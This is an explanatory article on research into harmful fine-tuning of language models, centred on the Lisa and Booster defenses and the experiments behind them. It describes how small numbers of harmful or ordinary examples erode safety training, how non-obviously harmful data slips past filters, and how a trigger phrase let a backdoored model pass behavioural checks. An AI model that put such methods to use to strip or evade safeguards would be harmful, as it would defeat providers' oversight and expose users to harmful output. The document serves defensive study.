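# Fatih Ilhan and the defense of language models against harmful fine-tuning

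## Who is Fatih Ilhan, and why do he and his co-authors say fine-tuning can erase safety training?

Fatih Ilhan is a machine learning researcher at Apple. As a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, he co-wrote several papers on harmful fine-tuning, a weakness in how companies customize large language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, a step called safety alignment. Some companies then sell fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's own examples. If some of those examples are harmful, whether by intent or by accident, the model may start answering requests it used to refuse. Ilhan and his co-authors argue that a small share of harmful examples is enough to do this, that the damage does not show in the model's performance on the customer's task, and that providers should make models more resistant by changing how they train them.

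### Career and authorship

Ilhan took a bachelor's degree (2019) and a master's (2021) in electrical and electronics engineering at Bilkent University in Ankara, then a PhD in computer science at Georgia Tech under Ling Liu, with summer internships at IBM Research. The announcement *PhD Defense by Fatih ILHAN* set his thesis defense for 13 November 2025. His dissertation is about how to run and fine-tune large vision and language models with little memory, computing power or network capacity. Its abstract does not mention safety. On his website, Ilhan says his current focus is on-device machine learning and lists AI safety among several other subjects he has worked on.

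Tiansheng Huang, also of Georgia Tech, is the first author of the safety papers. Ilhan is third of five authors on two defenses, Lisa and Booster, and on the group's survey of the field. He is not an author of the group's first defense, *Vaccine* (2024), by Huang, Hu and Liu. In the survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues report that all five authors worked out the framework in meetings, and that Huang collected and sorted the papers while the others checked the sorting. The positions described below therefore belong to the authors jointly.

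### The service and the 2023 discovery

Fine-tuning-as-a-service has two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider takes a pre-trained model, which has only learned to continue text, and trains it on harmful questions paired with safe answers. The provider does this once. In the fine-tuning stage, which repeats for every customer, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on them and hosts it on its own servers. A provider could redo the safety training after each job, but Huang and colleagues say providers usually don't because alignment datasets are large, so retraining for every request would be expensive, and because the extra training can undo part of what the customer paid for.

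Several teams found the weakness at nearly the same time in the autumn of 2023, and the survey credits seven papers with the discovery. In one of them, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful requests with compliant answers, which cost less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use prohibited by OpenAI or Meta, and had GPT-4 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. On Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised it from 0.3 to 50 percent, and fifty examples raised it to about 80 percent. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, while the ten-example attack on Llama updated the model's parameters only five times.

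In a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the same researchers note that the fine-tuned model also answered requests about bombs and malware, although they had never trained it on those tasks. They infer that fine-tuning had removed a guardrail and exposed behavior that was already there.

Customers can also make a model less safe unintentionally by fine-tuning it on harmless data, though the effect is smaller. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent with Alpaca and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent with Dolly. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from under 1 percent to 16.1 percent with Alpaca and 12.1 percent with Dolly. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose its earlier training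 as it learns new material, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

### Who controls the data and who controls the training

The Georgia Tech group turned these findings into a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do. In Huang and colleagues' version, a customer uploads a dataset in which a share p of the examples, called the harmful ratio, is harmful and the rest is ordinary. The ratio may be zero. The customer controls only the data. The provider chooses the training algorithm and its settings, may filter or alter the upload, and deploys the resulting model. The provider also holds the alignment data and a set of harmful questions with harmful answers for building defenses. This second set must not overlap with the attacker's examples, because otherwise a test wouldn't show whether the defense works against attacks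 it hasn't seen.

Some customers damage a model's safety training by accident, by uploading data from their own business that they could not or did not clean. Ilhan and his co-authors consider this the more common case. They also describe a customer who deliberately tries to frame the provider. This customer uploads harmful examples, asks the fine-tuned model harmful questions, and presents the answers as evidence. The provider cannot easily disown answers that came from its own servers. As an example of a law that might apply, they name California's SB 1047, but the state's governor vetoed that AI safety bill in 2024, which weakens this motive. Other attackers, such as those Qi and colleagues have in mind, simply want a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

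Qi and colleagues also include people who download an open-weight model, one with published parameters, and train it themselves. The Georgia Tech threat model leaves them out. This limits the reach of the whole program, because a person training a downloaded model has no reason to run the provider's defense.

### What the group measured

A defense under this threat model has to keep the model safe while still letting it learn the customer's task. The group measures safety with the harmful score, which is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model (a second model trained to recognize unsafe text) flags as unsafe. A lower score is better. The group measures learning with fine-tune accuracy, which is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the customer's task.

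The main numbers come from *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the version of Llama2-7B without Meta's safety training and safety-trained it themselves, because they needed the alignment data to track how well the model retained it. They used safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples, mostly movie-review sentences from SST2 that it had to label as positive or negative, with harmful BeaverTails examples mixed in. For comparison, they ran the same fine-tuning on a model that had never had safety training.

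| Harmful examples in the data | Harmful score, with prior safety training | Harmful score, without it | Task accuracy, with prior safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.6 | 24.1 | 95.3 |
| 5% | 49.1 | 54.9 | 95.3 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 55.0 | 95.0 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 55.7 | 95.8 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 53.5 | 95.3 |

At 5 percent, 250 of the 5,000 examples were harmful. They raised the harmful score from 34.6 to 49.1 but left task accuracy unchanged, so anyone who checked only whether the model could label reviews would have noticed nothing. The comparison model is better evidence that fine-tuning can "erase" safety training. Relative to that model, earlier safety training still lowered the harmful score by about six points at 5 percent, but it made no measurable difference at 30 percent.

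The starting score of 34.6 was measured after fine-tuning on clean reviews, not on an untouched model, and it means that the moderation model already rated more than a third of the answers unsafe. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat began the 2023 experiments with at most 5.5 percent of answers at the worst rating. The scales differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the group's safety training was probably a good deal weaker than a large developer's. The 24.1 in the third column is odder, because it makes the model without safety training look safer on clean data. Perhaps a model trained on little except one-word labels gives fewer full answers of any kind, including harmful ones, in which case a low harmful score is not always a sign of good safety training.

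The clean reviews did hardly any harm. The score was 34.6 with them and 34.0 when Huang and colleagues spent every training step of the second stage on safety data instead of the customer's. SST2 trains a model to print a label, while Alpaca and Dolly train it to comply with general instructions, which may explain why the 2023 results on harmless data seem to conflict with this one.

### Forgetting and revival

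The survey gives two explanations for why fine-tuning can erase safety training, and both depend on a quantity called the loss. For a question with a given answer, the loss is −log p(answer | question), where p is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss over the customer's examples. That total doesn't include the provider's safety data, so nothing in the process preserves the earlier safety training.

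One explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget its safety training. Huang and colleagues track the alignment loss, the model's loss on harmful questions paired with safe answers. Their safety training brings this loss almost to zero. Fine-tuning raises it again, and it rises further when the upload contains more harmful data. In a model without safety training, the loss starts high and stays high. Huang and colleagues also examined the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for a piece of text. For the same safety examples, the embeddings moved further from their original values as the share of harmful data grew. Huang and colleagues had built Vaccine on this finding. It is a form of safety training that deliberately disturbs the embeddings so that the safe answers can survive later disturbance.

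The other explanation is revival. The authors' premise is that a pre-trained model has absorbed harmful material from its training text and that safety alignment only covers it, like "a delicate veil". To test this, they fine-tuned one copy of the safety-trained model on only harmful data and another on only SST2 movie reviews, and tracked each copy's harmful score and harmful loss (the loss on harmful answers to harmful questions). The harmful score climbed steeply during training on the harmful data but hardly moved on the movie reviews. The harmful loss fell sharply on the harmful data and rose slightly on the reviews.

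The loss also fell on harmful examples that the model had never seen, which is more informative than the expected fall on the training examples. A model that becomes more willing to give harmful answers in general after training on a limited set of examples probably had most of the material already. This agrees with what the 2023 team inferred from its bomb and malware prompts.

Ilhan and his co-authors call the drift and the falling harmful loss only plausible reasons for the unsafe answers. The curves move together, but that doesn't show which change is the cause. The two explanations also partly overlap, because making a safe answer to a question less likely tends to make a harmful one more likely, and vice versa. The distinction is still useful because it points to different remedies. If forgetting is the problem, the provider should protect the safety training, as Vaccine and Lisa try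 to do, and if revival is the problem, the provider should make harmful material harder to relearn, as Booster tries to do.

### Defenses by stage

Huang and colleagues sort defenses by the point at which the provider intervenes. The current version of the survey has four such points.

The earliest stage for a defense is pre-training, where a developer removes harmful text from the corpus so that there is less for later fine-tuning to revive. Vaccine and Booster work at the next stage, alignment, as do methods that make a model's general abilities collapse if someone later trains it on harmful data, leaving it useless. Defending at this stage is efficient because the provider does the work once and every customer's model inherits the protection, but the provider has to prepare for data it has not seen.

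Defenses at the fine-tuning stage change how the model is trained on each customer's data, so they add work to every job. Some limit how far the model may move from its safety-trained state. Some, including Lisa, train on safety data alongside the customer's. Others change the instructions that accompany the prompts, or filter the uploaded data. In an early trial of mixing, Qi and colleagues added 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones. The share of worst-rated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above the original model's 1.8 percent.

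The last group of defenses repairs the model after fine-tuning, for example by finding the parameters most responsible for harmful answers and setting them to zero. These methods make the fewest assumptions about how the damage happened.

The survey does not identify which group of defenses works best. Researchers tested the defenses against different attacks and on different data, some only on harmful uploads and some only on harmless ones, so the published results do not support a ranking.

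### Why not filter the uploads?

A provider can filter out harmful examples before training, but this helps much less when most of the data is harmful. Huang and colleagues tested it using the BeaverTails moderation model as the filter. When 10 percent of the data was harmful, filtering cut the harmful score from 46.2 to 35.0, about the same as training on clean data. When 80 percent was harmful, the score fell only from 45.4 to 43.2. The filter's error rates explain much of this difference. It misses 7.71 percent of harmful examples and wrongly discards 3.64 percent of harmless ones. If 500 of 5,000 examples are harmful, about 39 get through and make up less than 1 percent of the remaining data. If 4,000 are harmful, about 308 get through and make up roughly a quarter of it.

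So a simple filter works well against careless customers but poorly against determined ones. Even the good result may be overstated, because the same moderation model also scored the answers, and it is likely to miss the same kinds of harm in the output that it misses in the data.

Filters have improved since the first attacks. In 2023 OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used for training, while GPT-4, working as a judge, caught all 100. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content. None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged any of them, and training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-rated answers from zero to 87.3 percent. In 2025 the Georgia Tech group reported in Virus, an attack paper summarized in Huang and colleagues' survey, that filtering training data is not enough on its own, because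 harmful examples can pass a filter and still do damage. Filters for harmful content also cannot stop the milder loss of safety that comes from training on harmless data.

Providers have added a second check, on the finished model. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks it from deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's documentation from March 2025 describes an automatic scan that stops the job if the training data is too harmful, followed by an evaluation of the model before the customer can deploy it. Unlike a scan of the data, testing the model's behavior can catch damage from any kind of data. But it can also miss damage, as Qi and colleagues showed with a model that gave the worst-rated answers to only 4.2 percent of ordinary test prompts, but to 63.3 percent when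 the prompts contained a trigger phrase known to whoever had trained it.

Screening also causes problems for honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports the error "unsafe training file" for data described as clean and compliant, and another complains that a dataset can be blocked a month after it is prepared.

The market has meanwhile moved away from the arrangement the threat model describes. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations new to it on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1. OpenAI did not cite harmful fine-tuning as a reason in its notice.

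Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), published in October, promotes fine-tuning on customers' own data, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers it for open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. On both, the customer writes the training loop, the code that determines how each example changes the model. In the Georgia Tech threat model, the provider has that control. When the customer has it, the provider can still screen data and test the result, but it cannot rely on a defense like Lisa, which changes the training procedure. A defense like Booster would have to be in the model before fine-tuning starts, and for an open-weight model that is up to the developer who released it.

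## How does Lisa protect a model while it is being fine-tuned?

Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", changes the fine-tuning stage and is meant to keep the model from forgetting its safety training. The provider keeps training the model on safety data while training it on the customer's data, and limits how much the model can change at a time. Huang and colleagues, with Ilhan as third author, presented the method at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference. Because the provider has to use Lisa on every customer's job, the researchers wanted it to need little extra computation.

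### Alternating between two datasets

Let w be the model's parameters. The provider wants to minimize f(w) + h(w), where f(w) is the alignment loss on its own safety data and h(w) is the loss on the customer's data.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a few examples. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes every step on the customer's data. The group's first idea, bi-state optimization, was to take K1 steps on safety data, then K2 steps on the customer's data, and repeat the cycle until training ends. Each block of steps starts from the parameters the previous block produced, and the last block uses the customer's data.

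Alternating in blocks of 500 steps lowered the harmful score somewhat. When 5 percent of the customer's data was harmful, Huang and colleagues measured a score of 41.7, compared with 49.1 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When 40 percent was harmful, the scores were 50.7 and 52.8. Accuracy on the customer's task, labeling movie reviews, hardly changed.

But this version uses half of its steps for safety data, so a provider must double the total number of steps to train on the customer's data as much as usual. The researchers therefore tried smaller shares, keeping each cycle at 1,000 steps and the harmful ratio at 10 percent. The harmful score was 37.3 with 900 safety steps per cycle, 46.0 with 500, 48.4 with 100, and 51.6 with none, so 100 safety steps were only about three points better than no defense.

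### Excess drift

Huang and colleagues attribute this to "excess drift". Drift is the distance between the model's parameters at the end of one block and the end of the next. A long block of customer steps can move the model far toward parameters that suit only the customer's data, and a short block of safety steps may not bring it back. In their measurements, the run with 900 safety steps and 100 customer steps had the least drift and the lowest alignment loss. It also came closest to settling at a point where no small change would lower the two losses combined.

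The authors offer this explanation as a conjecture, and these measurements cannot confirm it because the run with the least drift also had the most safety training, which could have lowered the harmful score directly. A better test would reduce the drift without changing the number of steps.

### The proximal term

Lisa does this by adding a penalty, called a proximal term, to the loss in both kinds of block:

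- Safety block: find the w̃ₜ₊₁ that minimizes f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²
- Customer block: find the wₜ₊₁ that minimizes h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

Here wₜ is the point where the last customer block ended, and w̃ₜ₊₁ is the point where the safety block has just ended. The term ‖w − wₜ‖² is the squared distance between the current parameters w and wₜ, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls the model back toward the last switching point with a force proportional to its distance from that point. At every switch, the program resets this point to the model's current parameters. The model can therefore move only a short way in each cycle, though it can still move a long way over many cycles.

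A toy example with a single parameter, w, illustrates the effect. The safety loss is w²/2, lowest at 0, and the customer loss is (w − 10)²/2, lowest at 10. Their sum is lowest at 5. The model starts at 0, and each block runs until it reaches the exact minimum of its penalized loss. A safety block that starts from a then ends at ρa/(1 + ρ), and a customer block that starts from b ends at (10 + ρb)/(1 + ρ).

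| ρ | Position after the first cycle | Where the model settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | swings between 0 and 10 |
| 1 | 5 | swings between 3.33 and 6.67 |
| 4 | 2 | swings between 4.44 and 5.56 |

Without the penalty, each block completely undoes the one before. Since training ends on a customer block, the customer receives the model at 10. With ρ = 4, the customer receives it at 5.56, near the best compromise.

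A stronger penalty also makes the model learn more slowly. With ρ = 100, the toy model would eventually settle very close to 5, but after 20 cycles it would have reached only 1.65. The group's standard training run also stops after 20 cycles, each 1,000 steps long. A model trained with Lisa can therefore look safe partly because it has not yet moved far from where it started.

### What the convergence theorem proves

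Huang and colleagues also prove that Lisa's training settles down under certain conditions. ρ must be larger than the smoothness constant L, which limits how quickly the slope of either loss can change as the parameters move and is 1 in the toy example. The proof also assumes that neither loss can fall without limit, that the loss surface is not too flat around the points where training might settle, and that some subsequence of the switching points approaches a limit. It further assumes that every block finds the exact minimum of its penalized loss.

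Under these conditions, the slope of the safety loss at the end of a safety block and the slope of the customer loss at the end of a customer block eventually cancel each other out. How fast this happens depends on how flat the surface is.

The theorem does not guarantee a good compromise between safety and the customer's task, because the two slopes are measured at different points. In the toy example with ρ = 4, the safety loss has a slope of 4.44 at 4.44, and the customer loss has a slope of −4.44 at 5.56. These slopes cancel even though the model is still swinging between the two points. With ρ = 0, the model swings all the way from 0 to 10, and the slopes still cancel because both are zero.

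The Lisa paper concludes that a sufficiently large ρ is necessary to guarantee convergence, but its proof shows only that it is sufficient. In practice, a block of 100 steps will not find an exact minimum. The paper also gives no estimate of L for a real language model, so readers cannot tell whether the default ρ = 1 meets the condition, and the case for Lisa rests on its experiments.

### How much it helps

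The main experiment uses the same Llama2-7B setup as the group's figures on undefended models, with 10,000 examples for the safety training. Lisa ran with 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps per cycle. Huang and colleagues also tested each half of the method alone. The columns from "No harmful data" to "30%" give the harmful score at each harmful ratio.

| Method | No harmful data | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
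|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Alternation alone | 34.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.6 | 46.12 | 95.18 |
| Proximal term alone | 31.4 | 31.6 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| Lisa (both) | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 39.58 | 94.75 |

Lisa lowered the average harmful score by almost nine points and accuracy by about half a point. The model already scored 33.9 before any fine-tuning, so Lisa mostly prevents further damage. With 5 percent harmful data, the harmful score rose 15.2 points with SFT and 2.7 with Lisa. With 30 percent, it rose 19.7 points with SFT and 9.7 with Lisa, so Lisa prevented about half of the damage. The score then leveled off, and even when all of the customer's data was harmful, it was 44.1 with Lisa and 52.6 with SFT.

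VLGuard, a simpler method that other researchers designed for models that handle images, achieved more than half of this improvement. It mixes safety examples into the customer's data instead of alternating between the two. Its average harmful score was 43.28, and its accuracy was slightly better than Lisa's. Vaccine, the group's earlier defense, had an average harmful score of 46.86.

The paper has no error bars, and SFT with 10 percent harmful data scored 51.6 in this experiment but 46.2 in another with the same stated settings. Alternation's average gain of about two points is therefore too small to be sure of. Lisa's gain is larger and appears at every harmful ratio above zero. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that Lisa lowered the harmful score on five smaller models, though the scores remained high.

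### Where the protection comes from

The proximal term alone gave the lowest harmful scores in the table, on average below the score before fine-tuning, but accuracy fell to 87 percent. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty on its own holds the model near its starting point, which is relatively safe but has not learned the customer's task. With alternation, the anchor moves at every switch, so the model can move further from that starting point. Adding the safety blocks to the proximal term raised accuracy by almost eight points but also raised the harmful score by seven. It seems that much of Lisa's protection comes from limiting how far the model moves, and that the safety data makes it less dangerous to loosen that limit enough for the model to learn.

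The group also varied ρ while keeping 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps in each cycle. As ρ rose from 0 to 10, the harmful score fell from 49.0 to 36.3, while accuracy fell only from 95.4 to 94.5. This is better evidence for the drift explanation than the first comparison was, because the amount of safety training stayed the same. It is still not conclusive, since a larger ρ also keeps the model closer to its safe starting point.

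The proximal term also makes the method less dependent on computationally demanding safety steps. Cutting them from 900 to 100 per cycle raised the harmful score by 11.1 points with alternation alone, but by only 5.6 points with Lisa.

However, keeping a model's parameters close to those of the safe model does not guarantee safety on its own. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give harmful answers while meeting this condition.

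### What it costs

Lisa's effect on accuracy was less predictable on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, which is a harder task than sorting movie reviews into positive and negative. Llama2-7B answered 22.1 percent of the problems correctly after SFT and 17.9 percent after Lisa, about a fifth fewer. Another table in the paper gives 14.3 percent for what appears to be the same Lisa setup. Accuracy fell from 6.6 to 2.4 percent on OPT-2.7B, a smaller model, but rose from 24.3 to 28.0 percent on Mistral-7B, an increase the paper does not explain. The harmful score fell by at least ten points on all three models.

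Lisa also reduces accuracy more for customers with little data. With 1,000 movie-review examples instead of 5,000, accuracy was 91.3 percent with Lisa and 95.1 percent with SFT. This may be because, as in the toy example, a smaller dataset means fewer cycles, so a model that moves only a short way in each cycle learns less of the task.

Lisa adds computing time and memory use to every customer's fine-tuning job. On the group's hardware, 1,000 training steps took 125.11 seconds with Lisa and 115.53 with SFT, an increase of 8.3 percent, and memory use rose from about 48 to 51 gigabytes because the program has to store the last switching point. The 1,000 steps with Lisa include the safety steps. If the provider kept the customer's full number of steps and added the safety steps on top, training would take about 20 percent longer than with SFT.

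### Adding a filter

Lisa does not need to know which examples are harmful, so a provider can filter the data first and use Lisa on whatever gets through. In their filtering experiment, Huang and colleagues tested Lisa with and without the filter on data that ranged from 10 to 100 percent harmful. The average harmful score was 45.9 with neither defense, 39.9 with Lisa alone, 39.1 with the filter alone, and 34.2 with both.

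Adding Lisa to the filter helps most where the filter is weakest. When 80 percent of the data was harmful, it lowered the score from 43.2 to 35.5. At every proportion of harmful data tested, the filter and Lisa together kept the score within two points of its value before fine-tuning. As with the filter alone, this result may be too favorable, because the same model did both the filtering and the grading.

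Lisa also works alongside Vaccine. On the movie-review task with up to 30 percent harmful data, the two together averaged a harmful score of 32.9, compared with 39.6 for Lisa alone, and lost less than one point of accuracy.

There is much less evidence on how Lisa handles harmless data that weakens safety. The group fine-tuned the model on a small set of ordinary instructions from Alpaca that other researchers had selected as especially damaging. The harmful score did not change with Lisa, but it rose only from 33.9 to 34.6 with SFT, so the attack did too little damage to test the defense well.

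### Limitations the authors acknowledge

Huang and colleagues are most concerned about Lisa's extra computation, because it grows with the number of customers. They also tested Lisa only on models that had learned safety through SFT. Leading developers generally use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers, and the group lacked the resources to test Lisa on models trained that way. Their test tasks were also simpler than holding conversations or acting as an agent.

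They think a complete solution will need defenses at both stages. They consider a defense at the alignment stage better for security and for running the service, but harder to design.

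## How does Booster prepare a model before any customer data arrives?

Booster changes the alignment stage and leaves the fine-tuning stage as it was. The provider trains its model so that later training on harmful examples has less effect, then starts every customer's job from that model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Booster*, which they presented as a talk at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

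The provider runs Booster once, not with every job as it does with Lisa. The group's earlier defense, Vaccine, also runs only once. In Vaccine, Huang and colleagues find the small shift in the model's hidden embeddings that raises the alignment loss the most for each batch of safety data, then train the model to give the safe answer despite that shift.

Vaccine uses only safe answers. RepNoise, introduced by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) in *Representation Noising*, also uses harmful ones. It trains the model until its embeddings of harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave less for an attacker to recover. Booster instead uses harmful answers to simulate the attack.

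### Harmful perturbation

Each fine-tuning step updates the parameters by the rule wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηg(wₜ), where η sets the step size and g is the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Moving against the gradient lowers the loss. If the gradient comes from a harmful example, the step lowers the harmful loss, and Huang and colleagues call this a harmful perturbation.

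Ilhan and his co-authors consider the training steps a model takes on harmful data to be the root of the problem, citing their test comparing harmful data with movie reviews. The provider cannot skip these steps because it does not know which examples are harmful, but it can try to reduce the effect of each one.

### The objective

During safety training, Booster looks for the parameters w that minimize

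f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

As before, f is the alignment loss. Here h is the harmful loss on the provider's own set of harmful questions with harmful answers, whereas in Lisa's formulas it was the loss on the customer's data. Dividing the gradient of h, ∇h(w), by its length, ‖∇h(w)‖, keeps only its direction, so the simulated step always has length α. The bracket is the harmful loss before that step minus the harmful loss after it, which measures how much an attacker would gain from one step. The first term trains the model to give safe answers, and λ sets the bracket's weight relative to that term.

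The bracketed term penalizes only the fall in harmful loss, not its level. TAR, a defense another team released about a month before Booster, instead raises the harmful loss that remains after a simulated attack. When Huang and colleagues tried something similar, the harmful loss exploded until the model repeated a single word in response to any prompt.

Over a short step, the harmful loss falls by roughly the length of the step times the slope, so the bracket is about α‖∇h(w)‖. If the gradient had length 2, the paper's default α = 0.1 would make the bracket about 0.2, and multiplying by the default λ = 5 would give a penalty of about 1.0. Halving the gradient would halve the penalty to 0.5, so by minimizing the penalty, Booster flattens the harmful loss near the released model.

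Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, had already penalized the length of a gradient to make image classifiers more accurate on new pictures. Booster applies a similar penalty to a loss that the provider wants to keep an attacker from lowering. But the penalty flattens this loss only locally. It doesn't control the slope further away, where a customer's job may end up because it can take thousands of steps.

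### Three gradients per step

Each step of Booster's training needs three gradients, where ordinary safety training needs one. The program computes the gradient of the alignment loss on a batch of safety examples, then the gradient of the harmful loss on a batch of harmful examples. It moves the parameters temporarily by the simulated step and computes the harmful gradient again at the new point, on the same batch. Finally, it goes back to the original parameters and takes the real step against

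∇f(w) + λ × [∇h(w) − ∇h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

The point reached by the simulated step depends on w, so the chain rule would multiply the last gradient in this expression by a further factor. That factor contains second derivatives of the harmful loss, which take a lot of computation for a large model, and Huang and colleagues treat it as 1. This introduces little error when α is small, because the difference between the two harmful gradients is already close to the gradient of α‖∇h(w)‖ and the omitted part shrinks with the square of α. Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of difference to avoid second derivatives.

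### An unexpectedly low starting point

In slides for his conference talk, Huang (2025) drew an ideal curve, which he called a fantasy, for the harmful loss of a model that learns nothing from harmful steps. Booster's measured curve falls, but much more slowly than the undefended model's. After 2,000 steps on data that was 10 percent harmful, the Booster model had a much higher harmful loss than the undefended model, as the objective intends.

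The Booster model also started with a lower harmful loss, which the group had not expected. Ordinary safety training raised this loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while with Booster it ended at 1.74. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the penalty changes how much learning safe answers reduces the likelihood of harmful ones. The Booster model still refuses to give harmful answers, but it predicts them almost as well as it did before safety training, so Booster does not seem to remove harmful material from the model. On Gemma2-9B, a Google model, the harmful score before any fine-tuning was 0.7 with Booster and 1.5 with ordinary safety training.

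### Results on small jobs

For the main experiment, the researchers safety-trained Llama2-7B on 5,000 safe answers and used 5,000 harmful answers for the simulated steps. They then fine-tuned it for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, a mix of SST2 movie reviews and harmful examples. The table gives the harmful score at each harmful ratio, which is the share of harmful examples in that mix. SFT is again the undefended baseline.

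| Method | No harmful data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 90.4 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 | 92.4 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 92.9 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 91.1 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 93.0 |

At 10 percent, Booster cut the harmful score by three quarters without losing accuracy. It did even better on Qwen2-7B, a newer model from Alibaba, where its harmful score was 1.6, compared with 25.5 for SFT and 9.5 for Lisa. On Gemma2-9B, the score was 11.2 for Booster, 64.3 for SFT and 30.8 for Lisa.

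The test favors Booster in one respect. The simulation and the attack used different harmful examples, but both sets came from BeaverTails, so the provider had prepared the model with the same kind of harmful data that the attack used.

RepNoise looks much weaker here than in its developers' tests. Rosati and colleagues attacked Meta's safety-trained version of Llama2-7B with up to 10,000 harmful examples. On their scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness never passed 0.13 with RepNoise but reached 0.74 without it. Vaccine hardly helped there except against the weakest attack. Each team's method did best in that team's tests, perhaps because teams tune their own method best, or because each defense suits the conditions its designers had in mind.

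### Larger jobs and open-ended tasks

Booster protects less well as the attack grows. At a harmful ratio of 20 percent, a quarter of the answers were unsafe. At a ratio of 10 percent, the harmful score rose from 8.3 with 1,000 examples to 33.6 with 2,000 and 50.9 with 2,500. At 2,500, Lisa scored about the same (51.5), and both were well below the undefended model's 75.3.

The number of harmful examples seems to matter at least as much as their share. With 150 harmful examples, the score was 14.2 in a job of 1,000 examples and 20.1 in a job of 1,500. With 200, it was 25.5 in a job of 1,000 and 33.6 in a job of 2,000. One would expect this if Booster flattens the harmful loss only near the starting point, since every harmful example pushes the model further from that point.

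Booster's weakest result is on AlpacaEval, where the customer's data consists of general instructions with answers by GPT-4. Booster scored 36.7, only four points below SFT's 40.7, while Lisa scored 14.3. The researchers made 100 passes over the 700 examples instead of 20, for about 7,000 steps, compared with 2,000 on the movie reviews. The longer training or the kind of task may explain the failure. For a customer who wants a general assistant, this test is more relevant than labeling reviews.

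### Booster against Lisa

Averaged over four tasks, the two defenses were about equally safe, with a mean harmful score of 14.63 for Booster and 14.98 for Lisa. Booster did far better on movie reviews and on sorting news articles (7.1 against 16.8), while Lisa did far better on AlpacaEval. They were close on GSM8K math problems, at 6.4 for Booster and 5.1 for Lisa. Booster was also more accurate on the customer's tasks, averaging 60.7 percent against Lisa's 57.2.

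The GSM8K figures are uncertain. SFT scores 14.8 in the main table at what should be a harmful ratio of 10 percent, but in an appendix table it scores 23.2 at that ratio and 14.8 at 5 percent. In the appendix table, Booster scores 9.5 at 10 percent and Lisa scores 10.0.

The appendix also shows that the two methods respond differently to a longer job. With 2,000 examples of math data, Booster's model had a harmful score of 38.5, compared with 9.8 for Lisa's, but it solved more of the problems (21.3 percent, compared with 16.1). Lisa repeats its safety training throughout the job, whereas Booster's protection is added beforehand and has to last until the end.

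The comparison may also understate what Lisa can do. Huang and colleagues tested four values of Lisa's penalty strength ρ and chose 0.01. In the Lisa paper, they used a default of 1 and measured a harmful score of 50.0 with ρ = 0.01 and 49.0 with no penalty. The best value may differ between the two setups, but a stronger penalty might have made Lisa safer here too, and probably less accurate.

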